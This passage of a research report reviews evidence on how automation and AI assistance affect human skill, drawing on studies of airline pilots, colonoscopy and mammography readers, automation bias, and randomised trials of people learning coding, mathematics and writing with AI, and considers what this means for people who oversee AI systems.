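where R(0) is a pilot's initial skill, t is the time without practice and λ is the rate of forgetting. Leonidov credits Casner and colleagues with finding that mental flying skills decline by about 30% in four months. At that rate a pilot would drop below Leonidov's minimum of 80% after about two and a half months. But Casner's pilots were flying regularly and took the test once, so their results contain no such rate.

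### Recent practice and long experience

If disuse causes the loss, pilots who have flown by hand recently should do better than those who did so years ago. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested this with 66 Boeing 737 pilots. In a simulator, they flew an approach with one engine shut down, a crosswind, and no autopilot, flight director or automatic throttle. At the last moment, cloud forced them to abandon the landing. Examiners judged that 78% of the pilots flew to a desirable standard and that 22% were tolerable but notably weaker.

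A pilot's total flying hours were unrelated to any measure of performance. Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the previous month held their airspeed more steadily. The correlation between the number of these approaches and variation in airspeed was −0.44, so recent practice accounted statistically for about a fifth of the differences between pilots in speed control. Poor speed control contributes to many accidents that involve hand flying. Pilots with more years of experience on older, less automated aircraft moved the controls somewhat differently but did not follow a more accurate flight path.

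Ebbatson compared each type of experience with more than 70 measures of performance, so chance alone would probably produce three or four apparent links for each. The study found 12 for recent practice and six for long-term experience. The evidence for recent practice is therefore stronger, especially because its link with airspeed was one of the clearest.

A larger study supports Ebbatson's conclusion. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an approach by hand using basic instruments. They were captains and first officers from short-haul fleets, whose pilots land often, and long-haul fleets, whose pilots make only a few flights a month. Fleet was the strongest predictor of accuracy, and long-haul pilots did worse. Recent practice predicted performance better than time since flight school or total experience did.

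*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. The captains had over four times as many flying hours, but they averaged only 3.4 landings in the past month, against 16.6 for the first officers. Seven captains (25.9%) and two first officers (6.7%) strayed outside the limits for keeping a licence, and the captains' typical deviation from the ideal path was more than twice as large. However, the captains were also 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft, so lack of recent practice may not explain the whole difference.

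These results show poorer hand control than Casner's, partly because the test was stricter. Casner's team counted an error only when the deviation needle reached the end of its scale, while Haslbeck and colleagues used a limit well short of that. A skill can lose precision for some time before serious errors appear.

Pilots can often fly by hand on ordinary flights, but some are reluctant to. Several pilots Ebbatson interviewed called this a "catch 22", because switching off the automation risks an immediate error and leaving it on lets their skills decay. Halldale's trade-press article *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that pilots avoid hand flying because they fear their airline's flight-data monitoring will flag their mistakes.

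### Pilots trained before and after automation

None of these studies compares pilots who trained before cockpits became highly automated with pilots at the same career stage who trained afterward. *Investigating Young Pilots' Perception, Training, and Reliance on Automation* (Bender, Hayden and colleagues, 2025) still lists a comparison between generations as future research.

The existing evidence shows little sign of a generational decline. In Haslbeck's study the younger pilots flew more accurately, although they had entered a more automated profession. Some of Ebbatson's most experienced pilots had spent much of their careers on older aircraft such as the Boeing 707, but time on such aircraft did not measurably improve accuracy. According to Haslbeck and colleagues, however, a 1995 study by Veillette found that pilots used to automated aircraft strayed further from the ideal path than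 a comparison group did. That difference could have come from recent practice rather than from how the pilots first learned to fly.

Part of the reason may be that student pilots still learn to fly by hand. Bender and colleagues interviewed four instructors and seven trainees, all aged 19 to 27. The instructors said they concentrated on manual flying and introduced most of the automation later. Six of the seven trainees said they would disconnect the automation and fly by hand if it gave them trouble. But the trainees were predicting their own behavior, and pilots can misjudge their own ability. Those in Gillen's study rated themselves more highly than their flying justified.

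Aviation is good evidence on deskilling (losing skills one had) but weak evidence on never-skilling (failing to acquire them). Casner and colleagues warn that their finding that hand-flying skills last assumes thorough initial training, and may no longer hold if flight schools reduce it. A profession that gives beginners AI from the first day cannot rely on such training.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings became unreliable, and the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. It fell into the Atlantic a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

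Haslbeck and colleagues cite the crash as a prominent sign of weak manual flying skills. The French investigators' final report, published in 2012, attributes it to a combination of causes. The pilots had not trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to handle unreliable airspeed there. The autopilot's sudden disconnection surprised them, and their cooperation broke down as they failed to understand what was happening. The cockpit did not clearly show that the speed readings disagreed, and the flight director at times gave cues that may have encouraged the pilot to keep the nose up. The stall warning also stopped when the measured speed fell too low, and could start again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response.

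The crash was partly a case of never-skilling because of the missing training. It also shows how hard it is to isolate skill as a cause. When Casner's team gave its 16 pilots false airspeed readings, 14 lowered the nose at the first stall warning and 15 diagnosed the problem. But those pilots knew they were in a simulator and probably expected something to go wrong.

### Safer flights and rustier pilots

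Airline flying became much safer during the decades when automation spread. Leonidov, who wants pilots to practise more, agrees with the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, that automation has generally raised safety. Better engines, navigation, weather information and training also contributed. If pilots did lose skill, the loss was too small to cancel the gains in safety.

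Pilots' loss of skill may still have caused deaths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pilots flying by hand would crash on 10 of every million flights, and that automation handles all but 1,000 of those flights, on which a pilot has to take over. If rusty pilots crash on three of those 1,000 flights and well-practised pilots on one, automation cuts crashes from 10 to three, but would have cut them to one if pilots had stayed in practice.

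Leonidov's review of safety reports suggests that the remaining accidents often involve the pilots' response. It identifies 73 cases between 2010 and 2024 in which airliner crews lost control in flight. In 41 of them (56%), the reports cited poor manual flying, slow recognition of the aircraft's condition, or wrong control inputs. This total is weak evidence that lost skill caused the accidents, because it combines failures of hand control with failures of understanding and does not show whether the pilots had once been better at either.

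Pilots' experience may understate how much skill people overseeing AI could lose. US and European rules require airline pilots to pass regular proficiency checks, and all the pilots in Haslbeck's study had four simulator sessions a year. Leonidov objects that such checks devote little time to hand flying. Even so, few lawyers or programmers have to show an examiner what they can do without AI, so they could lose more skill before anyone noticed.

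Aircraft automation also has narrow, well-specified tasks. An altimeter shows whether an autopilot set to hold 30,000 feet is doing so, and the autopilot often disconnects with a warning when it can't handle the conditions. A language model, however, can leave a necessary clause out of a contract without any warning. Reviewing that contract takes skills closer to the cross-checking and diagnosis that Casner's pilots struggled with than to manual flying.

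In other ways a pilot's task is harder. When automation fails in flight, the crew may have only minutes to respond and must rely largely on memory. Someone reviewing a contract can usually look things up, ask a colleague or wait until the next day. A reviewer who finds errors every week also gets regular practice at spotting them, while a pilot may go years without facing a serious failure. Reviewers would get less of this practice as AI systems became more reliable.

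## What AI assistance does to doctors' skills

Doctors who examine the bowel are a closer parallel to people overseeing AI than pilots are, because some of them sometimes work with an AI tool and sometimes without one. In a colonoscopy, a doctor threads a flexible camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Newer AI systems mark suspected growths on the live video. Hospitals already track the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma, because higher rates are associated with fewer later cancers. Researchers can therefore measure doctors' unaided performance in ordinary practice, without a simulator.

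### The Polish colonoscopy study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared unaided colonoscopies at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced AI in late 2021. The centres were part of a randomised trial of AI in cancer screening, in which the tool switched on automatically on some dates and off on others. The study covered the centres' diagnostic patients, who came for reasons such as bleeding or a change in bowel habits and had AI or not depending on the day. Chance therefore influenced which patients had AI in the second period, but the comparison between the two periods was not randomised.

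The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience. The researchers left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI tool arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 unaided examinations (28.4%) before the tool arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards.

The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the true rate had not changed, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time (chi-squared test, p = 0.0089). After adjusting for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms and for differences between doctors, the researchers found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were about 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

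The doctors found advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, about as often as before, and found cancer in eight patients compared with six before. These numbers are too small to rule out a moderate change. Detection fell at all four centres, and fell most at the two where it had started highest. At one of these, it fell by 12.1 percentage points from 39.7%. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that regression to the mean might explain these large drops, since an unusually good three-month period tends to be followed by a more ordinary one even if doctors' skills have not changed.

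On days when the tool was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 examinations. That rate was higher than on the AI-free days of the same period, but no higher than before the tool arrived. Using AI may have weakened the doctors' own ability to find adenomas so much that its help only partly made up for the loss. The patients in the second period may also have had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered the rate on both kinds of day.

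### What else could explain the fall

The second group of patients included more men, who have more adenomas, which should have raised detection. But it was also slightly younger, and the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over. The adjustment used only two age bands, so it could have missed age differences within each band. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025), a gastroenterologist at Stanford, considers such differences likely. Doctors also find less when they hurry the inspection, which they do while pulling the camera out. Zhou points out that the study has no figures for how long this took, known as the withdrawal time.

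The two periods also differed in the number of examinations, which rose from 795 in the first to 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that a heavier workload could have tired the doctors or left them less time.

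The paper gives a reason for the rise in examinations that makes tiredness less likely. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free slots for diagnostic patients from their waiting lists. These extra examinations at least partly replaced screening ones that the study did not count, so the doctors may not have been much busier. But the suspension also changed which patients came, only weeks after the centres introduced AI. Patients who had been waiting may have been less urgent cases with fewer growths to find. Budzyń and colleagues list the suspension as a possible confounder, and adjusting for age and sex cannot fully remove its effect.

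Even if the fall was real and AI caused it, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months, and thought the doctors might have changed their habits instead. They also did nearly half of the second period's examinations without the tool, so they had not stopped practising. For comparison, *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes accountants who had relied on an automated accounting system for more than a decade and, when they lost it, had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

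Budzyń and colleagues assume that relying on AI reduces doctors' effort and attention, leaving them less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues, in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the image when AI was marking growths. Levartovsky and Kopylov, two gastroenterologists who wrote to the journal about the study, take this to mean that doctors wait for the marks instead of searching systematically. But the experiment recorded this effect while AI was on. It could explain the Polish result only if doctors also searched less systematically on days when the tool was off.

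In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the change more favourably, as "skill reallocation". If a tool reliably spots growths, doctors may spend less effort on watching every frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this harmless unless hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong. They also say the Polish study shows reallocation already happening, but the data do not support this, because Budzyń and colleagues did not measure whether the doctors had improved at anything else.

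In their published reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Yuichi Mori describe the study as "hypothesis-generating" and say that better trials must establish "whether this effect is genuine". Others have been less careful. A commentary in the same journal, quoted in a Scimex media release, called the study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling, and Lenharo writes in *Nature* that it shows "how quickly AI tools can erode human abilities".

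### Studies from Norway and Japan

Mori also worked on the closest attempt so far to repeat the result, and it came out differently. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (any growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 millimetres, rather than adenomas, which a laboratory has to confirm.

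The six experienced doctors found such polyps in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after losing it. Three did worse at the end than at the start, and three did better. The odds ratio for the last phase against the first was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). A lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate therefore looks unlikely for polyps of this size, though a smaller one is possible. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. The difference between the first and last phases nearly disappeared after the analysis adjusted for which doctor did each examination.

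The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary and fade once the tool is gone. If so, the doctors kept their knowledge, which would help a hospital that had to work without AI for a few months. This is less reassuring for oversight, because people who oversee an AI system keep using it, and the effect would last for as long as they used it.

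The Norwegian study also has weaknesses. All the doctors went through the phases in the same order, so growing experience could have hidden a loss of skill, especially among the beginners. Some beginners did very few examinations in the last phase, and one did only 14. The researchers also ignored polyps under 5 millimetres, so they would have missed a decline confined to polyps that small. The decline in the Polish study may have been of this kind, since detection of advanced adenomas hardly changed.

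A Japanese hospital that installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms provides longer-term evidence. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors there from January 2021 to December 2023. The study matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it, and kept a running tally of detections to track the doctors' performance. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that there were 53 doctors. Those whose detection rate was at least 25% before AI arrived kept improving in their unaided examinations, while those who started below 25% neither improved nor got worse.

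| Study | Unaided work compared | Doctors | Unaided detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, Poland | Before AI, and on AI-free days in the months after it arrived | 19, all experienced | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, Norway | Before AI, and after its removal | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced | No significant change in either group |
| Okumura and colleagues, Japan | Over three years, in rooms without AI | 53, no novices | Rose among high detectors, held steady among low detectors |

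The Japanese study is reassuring about disuse, because the doctors had three years to lose their skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, welcomes it but notes that it covered a single hospital and that developers of the AI system were among the authors. The editorial also says that the Polish decline was greatest in less experienced doctors, although none of the 19 was inexperienced. Because the Japanese study had no group of doctors who never used the tool, any improvement may have had causes unrelated to AI, and the doctors might have improved faster without it.

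*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the journal, drew a more worrying conclusion from the same data. It points out that doctors found adenomas of 6 millimetres or more, and invasive cancers, significantly more often in the rooms without AI. The rate for invasive cancer was more than double. The letter suggests that the tool draws doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. That would be a serious fault in the combined system, and the overall detection rate would hide it because a tiny adenoma counts as much as a large one. But patients were not randomly assigned to rooms, and sicker patients may have ended up more often in rooms without AI, since matching can correct only for the differences that researchers record.

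A hospital in Montreal saw a pattern similar to the Polish one, but over hours instead of months. According to *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection*, doctors using AI found adenomas in 49.9% of their first three examinations of the day and in 39.9% of later ones. Without AI, they found them in about 40% throughout the day. Doctors don't lose a skill between morning and afternoon, so they probably grew tired of the alerts. Attention can clearly change detection rates by more than the six points at issue in Poland.

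### Experts and wrong suggestions

Colonoscopy studies mostly show how doctors perform when AI is off, but an overseer usually works with AI on and has to notice when it is wrong. Researchers test this by deliberately giving experts false AI suggestions.

Sánchez reports that in the mammography experiment with 27 radiologists, inexperienced readers rated only 19.8% of images correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong, compared with 24.8% for moderately experienced readers and 45.5% for very experienced ones. The very experienced readers were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to resist a false suggestion, but they still rated more than half of these images incorrectly.

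Other experiments have found much smaller effects. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. Their estimates improved overall, but in 7% of cases wrong advice led them to abandon an initially correct answer. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the experts rely more heavily on the wrong advice, so their errors grew. A fuller account, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), concludes that automation bias was probably not the main bias affecting their decisions.

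The lowest figure comes from *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), which reports a randomised trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without AI. They were considerably more accurate with AI, but they did harm by adopting a wrong AI answer in 12 observations, or 0.2% of the total.

These percentages look contradictory mainly because they are shares of different things. The lung trial's harm rate is a share of all observations, including the many in which the AI was right and could not mislead anyone. The mammography figures cover only images with a wrong suggestion. If a tool is wrong in 2% of cases and doctors follow it in half of those, it misleads them in 1% of all cases. Patients may reasonably care about the 1%, but the 50% is the better measure of whether doctors can oversee the tool. If the tool is accurate,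 harm can be rare even when oversight is very poor.

One possible safeguard is to have the AI withhold its uncertain predictions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this. Clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time on their own and 50% of the time when they saw inaccurate AI advice. When the system withheld its uncertain predictions, they chose correctly 55% of the time, but false negatives (cases they wrongly judged to be clear) became more common. Perhaps some clinicians took the absence of a prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

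Doctors can also recognise the right answer and still defer to the AI. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology trainees assessed breast images alongside a language model's estimates of cancer risk, some of which were wrong. When the estimate was wrong but the trainees put the image in the correct category, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to fit the estimate 19.4% of the time. Better training in reading images would not have prevented those errors, because the trainees had read the images correctly. Allan Tucker, another expert the Science Media Centre consulted, says that a doctor who overrules the AI and turns out to be wrong has to defend that decision, so agreeing can seem less risky. That pressure might produce errors like the trainees'.

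### Better results from less skilled doctors

Patients can still do better when doctors use AI, and the best evidence for this comes from Sweden. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to screening with AI or to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, the system determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and marked suspicious areas for them.

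Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group (95% confidence interval 76.4 to 84.2) and 73.8% in the other group (68.9 to 78.3). Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, so the radiologists did not find more cancers simply by recalling more women. Between screening rounds, doctors diagnosed 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its aim of showing that AI did not make this figure worse.

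The gains in colonoscopy are less consistent. In 44 randomised trials that Zhou cites, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that part of this gap doesn't reflect a real benefit, because doctors in those trials may have already grown used to AI and done worse than normal without it. In Poland, AI seems to raise detection by three percentage points compared with AI-free days in the same months, but to lower it by three compared with the months before.

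A large American study avoids this problem. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, analysed more than 330,000 colonoscopies at veterans' hospitals, some of which were randomly selected to receive AI devices. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the hospitals with devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. Doctors at the comparison hospitals did not have the devices, so the tool is unlikely to have worsened their performance. The benefit is therefore probably real, at least for adenomas; the devices made no difference to the detection of other growths. The study did not measure how well the doctors with devices would now perform without them, and the researchers write in the abstract that deskilling "remains undetermined".

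Doctors can easily get better results with AI while their unaided skill declines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a radiologist working alone finds 74 of every 100 cancers. The hospital then introduces a tool that marks 70 of the 100, and the radiologist accepts every correct mark. If the radiologist also finds half of the 30 cancers the tool misses, the two together find 85. Suppose the radiologist's skill then declines, so that they would find only 68 cancers alone and find only 10 of the 30 the tool misses. Together, the radiologist and the tool still find 80, more than the radiologist ever found alone. The hospital's records would show more cancers found than before AI, even though the radiologist had become worse at finding the ones the tool misses.

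In symbols, if *a* is the share of cancers that the tool marks and *q* is the share of the tool's misses that the radiologist finds, then

joint detection = a + (1 − a)q

In the example, *a* = 0.7 and *q* falls from 0.5 to 0.33. As in Gan and Gan's model, human skill adds less when the tool is better. With *a* = 0.95, the radiologist and the tool together would find 95% of cancers even if the radiologist caught none of the tool's misses.

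Joint detection matters most to a patient choosing between two hospitals, but oversight is better judged by *q* and the equivalent figure for false alarms, because these measure whether a person corrects the machine. The Swedish trial did not report *q*, and it could have succeeded with a high or a low one. The British mammography experiment by Taib and colleagues came closer to reporting it. Its readers found far fewer of the cancers that the AI missed when they read with AI than when they read alone.

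Unaided performance is only a rough guide to *q*, since a doctor may search well alone but poorly with a tool. It also matters for other reasons. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist also quoted by the Science Media Centre, warns that cyber-attacks and IT failures could make the AI unavailable without notice. Hospitals also need people who can judge images independently, so that they can check whether a tool has become less accurate or whether a new one is better. If those people have come to judge images the way the tool does, their agreement with it is weak evidence that it is right.

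Hospitals would struggle to notice a fall in *q* from their own records. Suppose 6 in every 1,000 women screened have breast cancer, and the tool misses one cancer in ten. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would then see about three cancers that the tool had missed. Catching two of them one year and one the next could easily be chance. Researchers avoid this problem by filling their test sets with AI errors, but seeing so many errors may make readers more suspicious than they would be in a clinic.

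## Whether people who learn with AI acquire the skill at all

The pilots and doctors whose skills may have faded had at least learned to work unaided first. People who remember doing a task know what they have to relearn, and a lost skill can come back quickly, as it did for the students in the 1960 flight-trainer experiment. The accountants Lenharo describes, from a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, had also once known how to do the tasks they forgot. They discovered the loss when they had to work without their accounting software, which contained no AI.

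An accountant who has only ever seen the software's figures may not notice when one is wrong, because noticing takes a sense of what the figure should be. Across generations, never acquiring a skill ("never-skilling") matters more than losing one ("deskilling"), because people who never learned the work will eventually train their successors. Rinta-Kahila expects that future programmers without hands-on experience may not understand the foundations of coding well.

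Researchers can test such forecasts by randomly assigning people to learn with or without AI, then testing both groups without it. Unlike the PISA figures on chatbot use, these trials can show cause and effect. So far they have found both losses and gains in skill.

### Software engineers and an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software engineers who had never used Trio, a Python code library for running several tasks at once, to learn it. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs. Everyone could read instructions and search the web, and half also had an AI assistant that could see their code and write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

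The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either way, the gap is large, at about three quarters of a standard deviation. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

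The gap was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code, the part of the quiz closest to overseeing AI. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so it is more tentative than the overall result. They suggest, plausibly, that engineers without AI learned more because they had more errors to fix. The median engineer without AI ran into three errors while programming, compared with one for the median engineer with AI. Some of the errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so fixing them would have taught engineers what the quiz later tested.

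Scores also varied widely within the AI group. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the group into six patterns of use.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
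| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant. Someone curious enough to ask how Trio works might have learned more than average anyway. The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, hardly more than the engineers without AI, so even the most studious users gained no clear advantage from using AI.

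People who typed out the assistant's code by hand scored about the same as people who pasted it in. The people who asked questions after getting their code worked almost exactly like those who had the assistant write everything, except that they then checked whether they understood the code.

### Mathematics pupils in Turkey

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports a much larger trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. The trial covered about 15% of the term's mathematics curriculum in three year groups. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised on set problems, then took an exam without books or computers. The researchers assigned whole classes to practise with an open chatbot, with a guided tutor, or with only their notes and textbook. Both AI tools ran on OpenAI's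 GPT-4.

Pupils without AI scored about 28 out of 100 in practice and 32 in the exam. Pupils with the open chatbot scored about 42 in practice, 48% higher than those without AI, but only 27 in the exam, 17% lower. Pupils with the guided tutor scored about 65 in practice, 127% higher than those without AI, and practically the same as them in the exam. The tutor therefore prevented the drop in exam scores, but pupils learned no more with it than they would have from a textbook.

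The 17% fall is relative. In absolute terms it is about five points out of 100, or a fifth of a standard deviation, much smaller than the gap between the software engineers.

The two tools differed only in their hidden instructions. One problem asked for the line through the point (−2, 3) that is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. A pupil who asked the open chatbot for the answer would usually get a full solution. The tutor was instructed to ask first what the pupil had tried and, if the pupil was stuck, to begin with a question about the slopes of parallel lines. If the pupil said the slope was 2, the tutor was supposed to point out that the equation was not yet in a form that shows the slope. To help the tutor respond, teachers had written out the correct solution to each problem and the mistakes pupils often make.

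The tutor differed from the chatbot in accuracy as well as in holding back answers. When the researchers put the pupils' most common request, "What is the answer?", to the open chatbot, it was right only 51% of the time. To check whether pupils did badly in the exam because the chatbot had taught them wrong methods, Bastani and colleagues paired each exam problem with a similar practice problem. The chatbot's faulty reasoning lowered pupils' scores on the practice problem, but they found no sign that it affected scores on the matching exam problem. Copying is a better explanation, and it fits the pupils' messages, which were mostly just requests for answers.

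A later experiment suggests that a more accurate chatbot would not solve the problem. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave American adults fraction problems and an assistant based on GPT-5, which already had the correct solutions. After 11 problems the assistant disappeared without warning, and participants did three more alone. They solved 71% of these, while people who had never had the assistant solved 77%. Most of the AI users (61%) said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65%. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%.

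The AI users had missed some practice and may also have lost patience, but a quarter of an hour is too short a time to forget fractions. In an earlier version of the experiment, AI users skipped 20% of the final problems and others skipped 11%, though in the better-designed repeat the difference in skipping could have been chance. Participants received the same pay whether or not they answered correctly, so an engineer or doctor at work might try harder.

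### Learners who kept what they gained

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents while their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during conversations. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better, while the most experienced became slightly faster but slightly worse.

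When the assistant occasionally failed, the researchers could see how agents managed without it. During these outages, agents who had been using the system outperformed those who never had, according to *The Economics of Generative AI*, an article from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Tsipursky adds that newer agents seemed to have picked up the habits of stronger colleagues. That makes sense, because the company had trained the system on its best agents' successful conversations. Although the outages were not a planned experiment, they interrupted real work that people had been doing with AI for some time, unlike the short trials.

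This result offers only limited reassurance about oversight, because the study measured how well agents served customers, not whether they caught bad suggestions. An agent who has absorbed the system's usual answers can keep working during an outage but may be no better at noticing when one of those answers is wrong.

Randomised trials have also found gains that persist without the AI. Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, taught more than 2,000 people five principles of professional writing, such as keeping it short. Some then practised by rewriting a cover letter with an AI tool that applied the principles, others practised alone, and others did not practise. On a new letter written without AI, those who had practised with the tool scored 0.38 standard deviations higher than those who had practised alone, and the advantage was just as large a day later. While practising,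 the AI users had typed about a quarter as much and reported less effort.

In a further experiment, Lira and colleagues found that people learned slightly more from the tool than from the comments of professional editors with an average of 25 years' experience. But graders scored the letters on how well they followed the five principles, which the tool was designed to apply. When other readers used the letters to choose which applicants they would interview, people who had practised with AI did no better than those who had worked with an editor.

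Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, tested ordinary chatbots on 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. The students had 35 minutes to read about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They then took a short test without AI. Students who had been allowed to use AI for the essay scored 6.7 percentage points (0.27 standard deviations) higher than those who had not. About three quarters of this gain remained a week later. AI access also led more students to cheat on the first test, but Contractor and Reyes calculate that this explains at most a modest part of the gain.

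These students mostly used AI to explain ideas, which let them spend 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and looking things up. The effects again depended on how students used AI. Those who had it draft the essay wrote somewhat better essays while they had access to AI, but that improvement was gone a week later when they wrote alone.

### What separates the results

The table compares how well people performed without AI after learning with it. Effects are in standard deviations, relative to people who practised or studied without AI.

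| Study | Skill | How the AI helped | Effect on unaided performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | Using a code library | Wrote code or explained it, as asked | −0.74 |
| Bastani and colleagues, open chatbot | School mathematics | Gave answers on request | About −0.2 |
| Bastani and colleagues, guided tutor | School mathematics | Gave hints and checked attempts | About 0 |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Fractions | Gave answers on request | −0.20 |
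| Contractor and Reyes | Knowledge of a new topic | Explained or drafted, as asked | +0.27 |
| Lira and colleagues, first experiment | Cover letters | Rewrote the learner's text | +0.38 |

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews these and other trials and concludes that results tend to depend on how much of the thinking the learner still does. Tsipursky suggests a similar explanation for the support agents, who could adapt a suggested reply and see how the customer reacted, whereas a pupil who copies a solution gets no practice. Fan calls this explanation strong and consistent but not yet established, because researchers have assigned people to different tools but let them decide how much to think.

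The writing study doesn't fit this explanation well. In its last experiment, people who did very little of the work, only looking at a letter the AI had revised, improved as much as those who practised with the tool. Extra effort can also be wasted. In another trial Fan reviews, students who received only prompts to reflect on their work were much less likely to revise it than students who were told directly what to change.

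Part of the explanation may be how much people learn when they practise without AI. In the writing study, those who had practised alone wrote no better a day later than those who had not practised at all, because nobody told them whether their letters were any good. A good example was bound to help by comparison. Someone programming without AI gets an error message when the code fails, and Liu and colleagues showed all their participants the correct solution after a wrong answer. Those learners could learn more from practising without AI, so they had more to lose by using it.

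The kind of skill probably matters too. People can learn most of what makes a cover letter good from one good example, but a finished solution to a mathematics problem doesn't show a pupil where they would have gone wrong. If this is right, AI is most likely to hinder the learning of skills that people build by making mistakes and working out what caused them, which are also the skills an evaluator needs most. The trials differ in too many other ways to prove this, and a single trial that taught both kinds of skill with the same tool would be a better test.

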